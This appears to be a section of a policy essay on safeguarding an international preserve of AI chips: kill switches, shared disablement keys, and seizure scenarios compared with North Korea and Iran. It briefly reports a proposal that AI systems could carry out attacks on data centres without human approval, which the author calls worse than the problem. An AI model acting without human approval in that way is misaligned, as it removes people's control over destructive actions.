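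Nvidia replied on 5 August with a blog post in English and Chinese, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies its author as David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official. The post denies that Nvidia's chips have kill switches and argues that they never should. A switch that a government can use is a single weak point that hackers can look for, and Nvidia's chips run in medical scanners, air-traffic systems and cars.

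Reber's main example is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the NSA introduced in 1993 and that let the government recover the keys. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it, and its existence damaged users' trust. Reber also rejects the comparison with phones that their owners can lock or erase remotely, because those features are optional and the owner controls them. Reber compares a built-in kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

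The post was also aimed at American policymakers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported that they were considering tracking requirements for advanced chips. The best-known bill was the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton had introduced in May 2025. As introduced, it would require exported AI chips to have location verification and exporters to report chips that had been diverted. It would also have officials study further security mechanisms, but it would not require a remote off switch. The bill is therefore more useful for counting chips before an agreement than for disabling them afterwards.

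Supporters of hardware controls reply that the alternatives are worse. CNAS (2024), an American think tank, warned that preventing misuse without export controls could require an intrusive surveillance regime. The Institute for Progress's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* argues that software is too easy to tamper with unless hardware secures it, and that purely cryptographic proofs still require far too much computation for AI. Petrie adds that chips with enforceable licences could be sold to customers whom export rules now exclude.

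They also deny that an off switch has to be a back door. In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025), one of the proposal's originators, says that owners must be able to trust the device and that it must contain no hidden channel for surveillance. Dalrymple cites a DARPA project that ran from 2013 to 2017 as evidence that engineers can write software without exploitable bugs. Open designs would let outsiders look for hidden functions. To address the single weak point, Petrie proposes using several different lock designs and requiring more than one party to approve a licence.

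Nvidia's objection is strong against a switch in every chip it sells but much weaker against one in a preserve, where the owner would have asked for the switch, no hospital would depend on the chips, and the control system would not need an internet connection. In a preserve, hackers are therefore a smaller danger than a disloyal monitor or a faulty alarm.

China's suspicion is harder to address. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the main objection to remote disablement as political, because whoever controls it gains leverage that many states will not accept. Even an open design may not reassure them. Aarne and Petrie cite the long-standing suspicion that the NSA planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards. They add that physical defences are harder to check than cryptography because the science behind them is less settled.

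They suggest that rival blocs could supply overlapping parts, or that each could build the enclosures for the chips the other uses. At a preserve, where both use the same chips, the United States and China could each attach a separate disabling device to every server. Neither government would then have to trust the other's device to work in an emergency. But each would have to accept that its rival's device might destroy the chips by accident or on purpose, so the rules for using the devices matter as much as their engineering.

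## Who gives the order to disable, and how a seizure would unfold

A disabling device is useful only if someone triggers it at the right moment. Planners of nuclear command systems have faced a similar problem since the 1950s. Feaver and Geers (2017), in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, call this the always/never dilemma. Nuclear weapons must always work when lawfully ordered, even after a surprise attack, and must never go off by accident or without authority. Measures that help meet one requirement often make the other harder to meet. For example, a country on high alert can respond sooner, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2024) warns that it may be more likely to start a war over a false warning.

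A preserve needs a system that disables the chips in a real seizure and leaves them alone otherwise. No system can do both perfectly, so the member states have to decide which mistake they would rather risk.

### How sure the monitors should be

An unauthorised nuclear launch could kill millions of people. An unauthorised order at a preserve of 10,000 chips would destroy about $300 million of equipment and stop a good deal of science. Let V be the value of the chips, L the harm if a captor gets them, and q the probability that the seizure is real. If the only choice is between disabling the chips now and losing them, disabling has the lower expected cost when

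q > V / (V + L)

The monitors should disable the chips once they are more than 1% sure if L is $30 billion, or 9% sure if L is $3 billion. Nobody can reliably price a forbidden AI model, but the threshold is low for any plausible value of L.

Monitors who permanently disabled chips at every alarm with a 1% chance of being real would probably destroy the preserve long before anyone tried to seize it. They need a cheaper first response, such as a reversible shutdown. Turning all the chips off for a day wastes about $160,000 of their value, assuming they last five years, and gives the monitors time to find out what is happening. The formula applies only when the monitors would lose the chance to permanently disable the chips if they waited any longer.

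### Five ways to assign the authority

The fastest arrangement lets the monitors at the site act alone. American presidents delegated authority to launch nuclear weapons in a similar way. According to Feaver and Geers, up to seven senior commanders held this authority at some point between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations, in case an attack killed the president or cut communications. An enemy can't block such a system by destroying the capital. But a commander with this authority must also have everything needed to use it, so nobody further down the chain of command can tell an unauthorised order from a lawful one.

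Feaver and Geers find the case for advance authority stronger for defensive weapons, such as nuclear-tipped air-defence missiles, because these are useful only briefly and their misuse may do less harm. Both reasons apply more strongly to disabling chips. Arceneaux, a political scientist, argues that states endanger stability when they delegate nuclear authority early in a crisis. That danger is smaller here because the monitors could destroy only the preserve's own property. However, a host that saw them preparing to disable the chips might rush to seize the chips first.

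A two-person rule would guard against a single disloyal monitor. *Two-man rule*, from The President and the Bomb, explains that the two launch keys in American missile silos are too far apart for one person to turn both. A preserve could also require the two monitors to have different nationalities.

A vote by the member states would be more legitimate but much slower. The captor or its allies might also be members. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, either the United States or China could block a decision. Votes are better suited to setting the rules in advance, which is how AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* proposes using them for flexHEGs.

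Another option is to give the United States and China each a switch that works alone. Neither country could then protect whoever seized the site by refusing to act. But either could destroy the chips for unrelated reasons, and one person in each country might make that decision. The Institute for Security and Technology (2020) found that in practically every nuclear-armed state, a single head of state has the authority to order the use of nuclear weapons.

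Under the last option, the chips fail unless someone keeps renewing permission. This works even if the captor detains every monitor and cuts every cable, because no order has to reach the chips. However, an accident could also interrupt the renewals. If a preserve renewed permission every hour, or 8,760 times a year, and one renewal in 10,000 failed for an innocent reason, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be 58%. A missed renewal should therefore only lock the chips. Permanent damage could follow after a day without renewal, or immediately if someone tried to remove the disabling devices.

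| Who decides | If the captor cuts all communications | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors at the site | They can still act | A disloyal or frightened monitor |
| Member states, by vote | They cannot act | Delay, or a veto by the captor's allies |
| Each rival power alone | Neither can act from abroad | Use of the switch in an unrelated dispute |
| Three of five key holders | They can act only if three are at the site | Capture or deception of several holders |
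| Nobody, because permission expires | The chips fail anyway | A broken connection |

### Shared keys

Governments can also divide the authority among several people so that no one person can use or block it. Schneier's *Sharing Secrets Among Friends* gives the example of five officers who each hold a key, any three of whom can launch a missile. Russia reportedly required two out of three people, according to *Threshold Schemes*, a section of a cryptography textbook.

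Mathematics can do the same for a secret code. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, a rule of three holders uses the curve

y = S + ax + bx²

S is the secret code, and a and b are random numbers. Each holder gets one point on the curve. Any three points determine the whole curve and therefore S, but two points leave every possible value of S equally likely. (In practice the method uses a special arithmetic on a limited set of whole numbers.)

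Suppose the preserve has five holders: one from the United States, one from China, the Director-General, and two from other member states. During a real seizure, each is reachable and willing to act with a probability of 0.9. During a false alarm, each mistakenly approves the order with a probability of 0.01. If these events are independent, the chance that at least three holders can give a real order is

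10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.991

Replacing 0.9 with 0.01 and 0.1 with 0.99 in the same calculation gives the chance of a false order, about 1 in 100,000 per false alarm.

| Rule | Chance that the holders can give a real order | Chance of a false order, per false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 99.999% | 1 in 20 |
| Any two of five | 99.95% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Any three of five | 99.1% | 1 in 100,000 |
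| Any four of five | 91.9% | 1 in 20 million |
| All five | 59% | 1 in 10 billion |

A three-of-five rule looks like a good compromise, and it is much better than two national switches. If either rival could disable the chips alone, the same assumptions would give a 99% chance of an order in a real seizure but a 2% chance of one in each false alarm. With ten false alarms a year, the annual chance of losing the preserve by mistake would be about 18%.

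These figures depend heavily on the five holders failing independently, and a capable attacker would try to make them fail together. If there is a 2% chance that a cyberattack cuts off all five at once, the chance that they can't give a real order rises from 0.9% to 2.8%. The chance of a false order rises more steeply, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, if one forged warning has a 0.1% chance of deceiving all five. Carter argued similarly in a 1987 analysis of nuclear warning, summarised by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2018), that separate sensors are very unlikely to give false warnings on the same day unless they share a flaw. The five holders should therefore use different equipment and different sources of information.

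The holders' chances of responding are also not independent, because soldiers who seize the site can detain everyone working there. If two of the five holders work at the site and are detained, all three of the others must respond, and the chance of that is only 73%. If only one works there, three of the remaining four must respond, and the chance rises to 95%. But holders abroad cannot help if the captor has cut the cables and jammed the radio links.

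Gustavus Simmons worked on this problem for missile batteries as a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory. His paper *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes* describes a battery of twelve officers who hold pieces of a code. In normal times the pieces are useless, even if all twelve officers combine them. When the commander expects an attack, one extra piece of information lets any two officers launch. The codes change after the crisis, so the officers lose that ability.

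At a preserve, the five holders could send the extra piece if troops gathered nearby. Any two of the twelve monitors at the site could then disable the chips without outside help. At the same 1% error rate, each false alarm would have about a 1 in 160 chance of producing a false order, some 600 times the chance under the ordinary rule. The members should therefore reserve this arrangement for crises. But because a surprise attack might leave no time to send the piece, two monitors of different nationalities should always have the authority to disable the chips if armed people force their way in.

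### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A applies the idea of rival switches to whole national industries. Its scheme of mutually assured compute destruction relies on codes that the rival must keep sending and on data centres in countries the rival can reach.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the planners recommend both methods because politicians may suspect that someone could hack the codes or hide a way around them, whereas troops outside a building are hard to fake. He hopes that destroying the computers with little bloodshed would give governments a way to avoid a third world war.

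Kokotajlo also wants whoever orders the destruction to lose a great deal by doing so. Otherwise, governments would threaten it over tariffs. But if destruction were impossible, one country could start an intelligence explosion and the others would have no way to stop it.

Luisa Rodriguez, the interviewer, objected that the threat might not be credible. If China broke the deal, the United States would have to wreck part of its own economy to punish it, and China might bet that it wouldn't. Kokotajlo accepted that something like this could happen. A future American president might decide that superintelligence had become safe enough to build, and the other governments might be worried but not enough to carry out their threat. Kokotajlo thinks this would still be better than today's race, because the world would have had several years to study the risks first.

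Tom Davidson of Forethought makes a stronger version of the objection. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects a first strike to bring retaliation. Under Plan A, the same expectation would discourage China from destroying American data centres after the United States broke the deal. China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, since the United States could otherwise rebuild quickly. By the later years of the scenario, this would mean destroying most of the physical economy on both sides. Davidson suggests that governments could let highly reliable AI systems carry out the attack without human approval.

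That remedy seems worse than the problem, at least for a preserve, where a simple timer on the licences would achieve much of the same effect. A preserve also avoids most of Davidson's objection. No country's economy would depend on 10,000 research chips, and the rivals would have little reason to retaliate against each other for the loss of shared property, so the threat to disable the chips is easier to believe. But it is also a weaker punishment, because a captor would lose only the computing power it had seized.

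*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a different objection to the plan, citing a scene in which a Chinese company makes a breakthrough that American regulators want to ban. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until China gives in. The plan expects governments to ban whatever most nations consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout". The critique argues that governments sign agreements to replace this kind of bargaining, and that they would hesitate to let a rival cripple their economy without first knowing how they would settle disputes.

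One of the plan's creators replied that the AI Futures Project had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better structure, and considered even a loose arrangement an improvement on the present. The critic answered that the lack of structure would itself stop governments from signing. A leader might also use the switch to gain some other advantage, for instance if the rival's economy depended more on AI chips. Radar can detect missiles in the air, but there is no comparable way to detect that an AI project has become dangerous, so the decision would fall to experts, who often disagree.

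The reply is reasonable for a scenario meant to start a discussion, but a preserve could not open on that basis. Its founders would have an easier task than the planners, because many of the events that should trigger disablement are visible. Monitors can tell when the host has locked them out or soldiers have entered the building. Secret misuse is harder to detect and closer to Plan A's problem, so suspicious jobs should lead to a pause and an investigation before anyone considers destroying chips.

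Kokotajlo also expects long arguments over who gets the power to destroy. Countries that host data centres would gain some of that power because the buildings are on their territory. This is a reason not to give a preserve's host any of the five keys.

### A fast seizure

Suppose the preserve keeps 10,000 H100s in one building. Every server has a damaging device, the licences last an hour, and the monitors have the authority described above.

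Two days before the seizure, satellite images show troops gathering 50 kilometres away. The host calls it an exercise, and the monitors don't know whether that is true. They may stop all jobs, delete models that nobody needs and ask the five holders for crisis authority. At this point the host has gained nothing. If the exercise is genuine, the two days of lost work will have cost about $330,000, and the host may be offended.

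In one scenario, soldiers break through the fence and an officer tells the guards that they have come to protect the building from terrorists. The monitors can't check this, but they don't need to, because the charter treats any armed entry without their consent as a seizure. Two monitors fire the disablement devices and erase the key that signs licences. They cut the power last because some devices may need it. If 5% of the chips survive, the host gets 500 working chips. With those, it would take about two months to pass the draft agreement's upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and about 80 years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's.

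Ten minutes later, the soldiers reach the control room. If the monitors have hesitated until now, they know exactly what is happening but can no longer do much about it. The host has 10,000 chips that will work until their licences expire. The soldiers may threaten the staff to make them issue new licences, so renewal should require a second signature from abroad. A broken cable would then block renewals and stop the preserve's research, which is a tolerable drawback.

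On the first day, the members have no contact with the site. If nobody has fired the devices by hand, they fire automatically after a day without contact, unless the host's engineers have disconnected them without setting them off. The host's gain depends on whether the engineers succeed. If they do, and the host also breaks the licences, it could pass the draft agreement's upper limit three days later.

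In the weeks after a seizure, the members would not know how many chips had survived. The devices might have sent a last report before the connection failed, and thermal images could show whether the building was using a lot of power, but neither would reveal chips that the host had moved. The members should assume that every chip they have not seen destroyed still works. If the host later apologised and invited the monitors back, they would have to count and test the remains before anyone restarted the preserve.

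### A slow seizure

A patient host could weaken the monitoring in small steps instead of sending soldiers, with no single step seeming serious enough to justify destroying $300 million of chips. The table is based on the assumption that the building has four halls with 2,500 chips each.

| Step | What the monitors know | What they may do | What the host gains if nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
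| The host delays visas for one country's monitors | The delay may be innocent | Refuse new jobs, and shut down any hall without monitors from both rivals | Fewer witnesses |
| The host closes one hall for "safety" | They can no longer see 2,500 chips | Cut the hall's power after a day and disable its chips after a week | A run above 10²⁴ FLOP in about 11 days |
| The host orders the monitors to leave | The host does not want witnesses | Disable every chip before they go | The same run on all 10,000 chips in about three days |
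| The monitors have gone | Only what satellites and intelligence agencies find | Nothing at the site | Time to use or move the chips |

North Korea went through the later steps in less than three weeks. On 12 December 2002 it announced that it would restart its nuclear reactor at Yongbyon and asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras. Ten days later North Korea's own technicians were removing them. It ordered the inspectors out on 27 December, and they left on the 31st. North Korea then extracted plutonium from about 8,000 spent fuel rods that the inspectors had been watching, and in October 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb.

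The inspectors in North Korea saw the breakout almost as it happened, but they had no authority or means to make the fuel rods unusable. Monitors at a preserve would have both. North Korea gave the inspectors four days, and even ten teams with hand tools could destroy 10,000 chips in a little over eight hours, so monitors would have enough time in a slow seizure, and the main risk is that nobody gives the order.

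Iran is a more complicated case because foreign attacks came before the loss of access. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites or enter an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared in 2025. The inspectors' only visits in the previous quarter were to the undamaged power station at Bushehr, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

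The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms, dates from the day the bombing began. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency can no longer establish the stockpile's size, composition or location. If a preserve's members lost access to a hall of working chips, they would similarly know how many it had held but not where the chips were.

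Some governments find Iran's reasons for refusing inspections persuasive. In September 2026 it called routine inspections under continuing attack "irrational" and "materially impracticable", according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026). It has also complained about an American reward for information on its nuclear programme. A preserve's host might also have a real grievance, such as a monitor who turned out to be a spy. The triggers for disablement should therefore depend on whether the monitors can do their work. If disablement had to wait until the members agreed on who was to blame, the host could use the chips in the meantime.

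The host could also exploit the deadlines. If the chips in a closed hall fail after seven days, the host could reopen the hall on the sixth day and close it again on the eighth. The charter should count the closed days over a year, and the monitors should check every chip in the hall before it restarts. Feaver and Geers describe the same difficulty with nuclear instructions, where publishing some of them helps deter an enemy but publishing too much shows the enemy how to defeat them. The preserve could publish its triggers and keep the details of the devices secret.

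### Whether the monitors would really do it

The monitors would have to destroy $300 million worth of irreplaceable chips, or $3 billion worth in a preserve of 100,000 chips. Plan A assumes that staff in a similar position would act.

The crews of the USS Pueblo and the EP-3 tried to destroy their classified material, with mixed results, and they were military personnel who knew which side they were on. A monitor might be a civilian engineer who has spent years keeping the machines running. The soldiers outside might belong to a friendly government, and they might shoot anyone who destroyed the chips. A monitor who disabled the chips by mistake would probably become widely known for it, whereas one who waited too long could say the situation was unclear. Most people in that position would be tempted to wait for instructions.

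Agreed triggers make the decision easier because the monitors only have to answer a factual question, such as whether armed people have entered without consent, rather than judge the host's intentions. Regular drills with disconnected devices would also help, and would show which monitors freeze. The charter should protect anyone who follows the triggers from prosecution and dismissal, even if the alarm is false. It should also let the devices fire automatically after a day without contact, so that soldiers gain less by threatening the monitors.

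Compensation would reduce the pressure from governments. The members could agree in advance to share the cost of a false order in proportion to their contributions. If a false order had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected cost for 10,000 chips would be $300,000 a year, less than a tenth of the wages for ten monitoring posts. The host could receive payment for its lost investment, but only if a tribunal found that it had not caused the alarm. Without that condition, a host that no longer wanted the preserve could deliberately cause an alarm to collect the payment.

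Money would not restore the science, since there would be no chips to buy. The members could keep a reserve in another country, but those chips would count towards the total that a captor might seize. They could also accept the loss and treat a false order as the end of the preserve. Accepting the loss would make everyone more careful with the devices, but probably also more reluctant to use them in a real seizure. A small reserve seems better, because monitors are more likely to act in time if they know a mistake would not end the project.

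Compensation is meant to keep the member states, which would bear the loss, from telling the monitors to hold back. It does not change a determined captor's mind. In the formula above, the order would still destroy chips worth V, but no single government or monitor would bear all of V.

### Sanctions

If some chips survive, other states have to stop the captor from using them. Sanctions, the usual first step, are slow. The UN Security Council did not impose sanctions on North Korea's weapons programmes until 2006, more than three years after the inspectors left.

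Iran's 2015 nuclear deal included a faster method that let any of its main parties restore the earlier UN sanctions, with no veto for permanent members of the Security Council. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September, though Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. More than a year later, inspections at the bombed nuclear sites had still not resumed. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that those three countries and the United States accused Iran of "stonewalling".

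A preserve's charter could copy the automatic part. The members might agree that, if a seizure occurs, they will immediately freeze the host's foreign assets and cut off spare parts, fuel and engineers. This could deter a small country with a lot of trade, such as Singapore or Switzerland, but would be less effective if a great power backed the host.

The usefulness of sanctions depends on how many chips the disabling devices leave working. A captor with 500 chips would need decades to train a model as large as Grok 4, which gives sanctions time to take effect, but one with 10,000 could exceed the draft agreement's limit before diplomats could agree on sanctions. Even 500 chips could run an existing model, and sanctions would do little to prevent that.

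### Attack from outside

The members could also bomb the building. The treaty notes on If Anyone Builds It count this as one advantage of gathering chips in declared places, because the other parties can destroy them more easily if a state keeps violating the treaty. Everyone would know where the preserve was and how many chips it held.

An attack on a seized preserve would have to come quickly, because a well-prepared captor could probably empty the building within a day or two. The 1,250 servers weigh about 160 tonnes in total, so nine lorries carrying 20 tonnes each could remove them. As Davidson warns about Plan A, a state that planned to break the agreement could also fly in troops to defend the site, and might have sabotaged the shutdown mechanisms beforehand. Davidson suggests banning the owner's forces from the area around its data centres. A preserve could ask its host to keep heavy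 weapons and air defences away from the site, but that would leave it more exposed to everyone else.

The captor might also keep the monitors in the building as hostages. The bombing of Iran destroyed or badly damaged enrichment plants, but it also made inspectors lose track of the uranium. Similarly, if bombs hit a preserve after some of the chips had left, the members might never learn how many were in the rubble.

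Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the best-known argument for this kind of threat in 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a state that feared a rival's AI project could sabotage it, first by covertly degrading its training runs and, if necessary, by physically attacking its data centres. Because every major power could do this, they argue, none would dare try to monopolise advanced AI, a condition they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and make them more transparent.

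Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, objected that such deterrence requires states to see how close their rivals are to superintelligence. Chip counts are a poor guide if better algorithms can replace chips, and progress might be too fast for intelligence agencies to follow. A government could then attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Friedman's warning about the hasty use of exposed data centres also applies.

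Sabotage is easier to threaten against a captured preserve than against a national AI programme. The members would know where the seizure began, how many chips were there and which rule the captor had broken. They could also write the host's consent to an attack into the charter, which would settle some legal questions beforehand. But if the captor were the United States or China, the members would have to threaten a nuclear power, and few would carry out that threat over 500 surviving chips.
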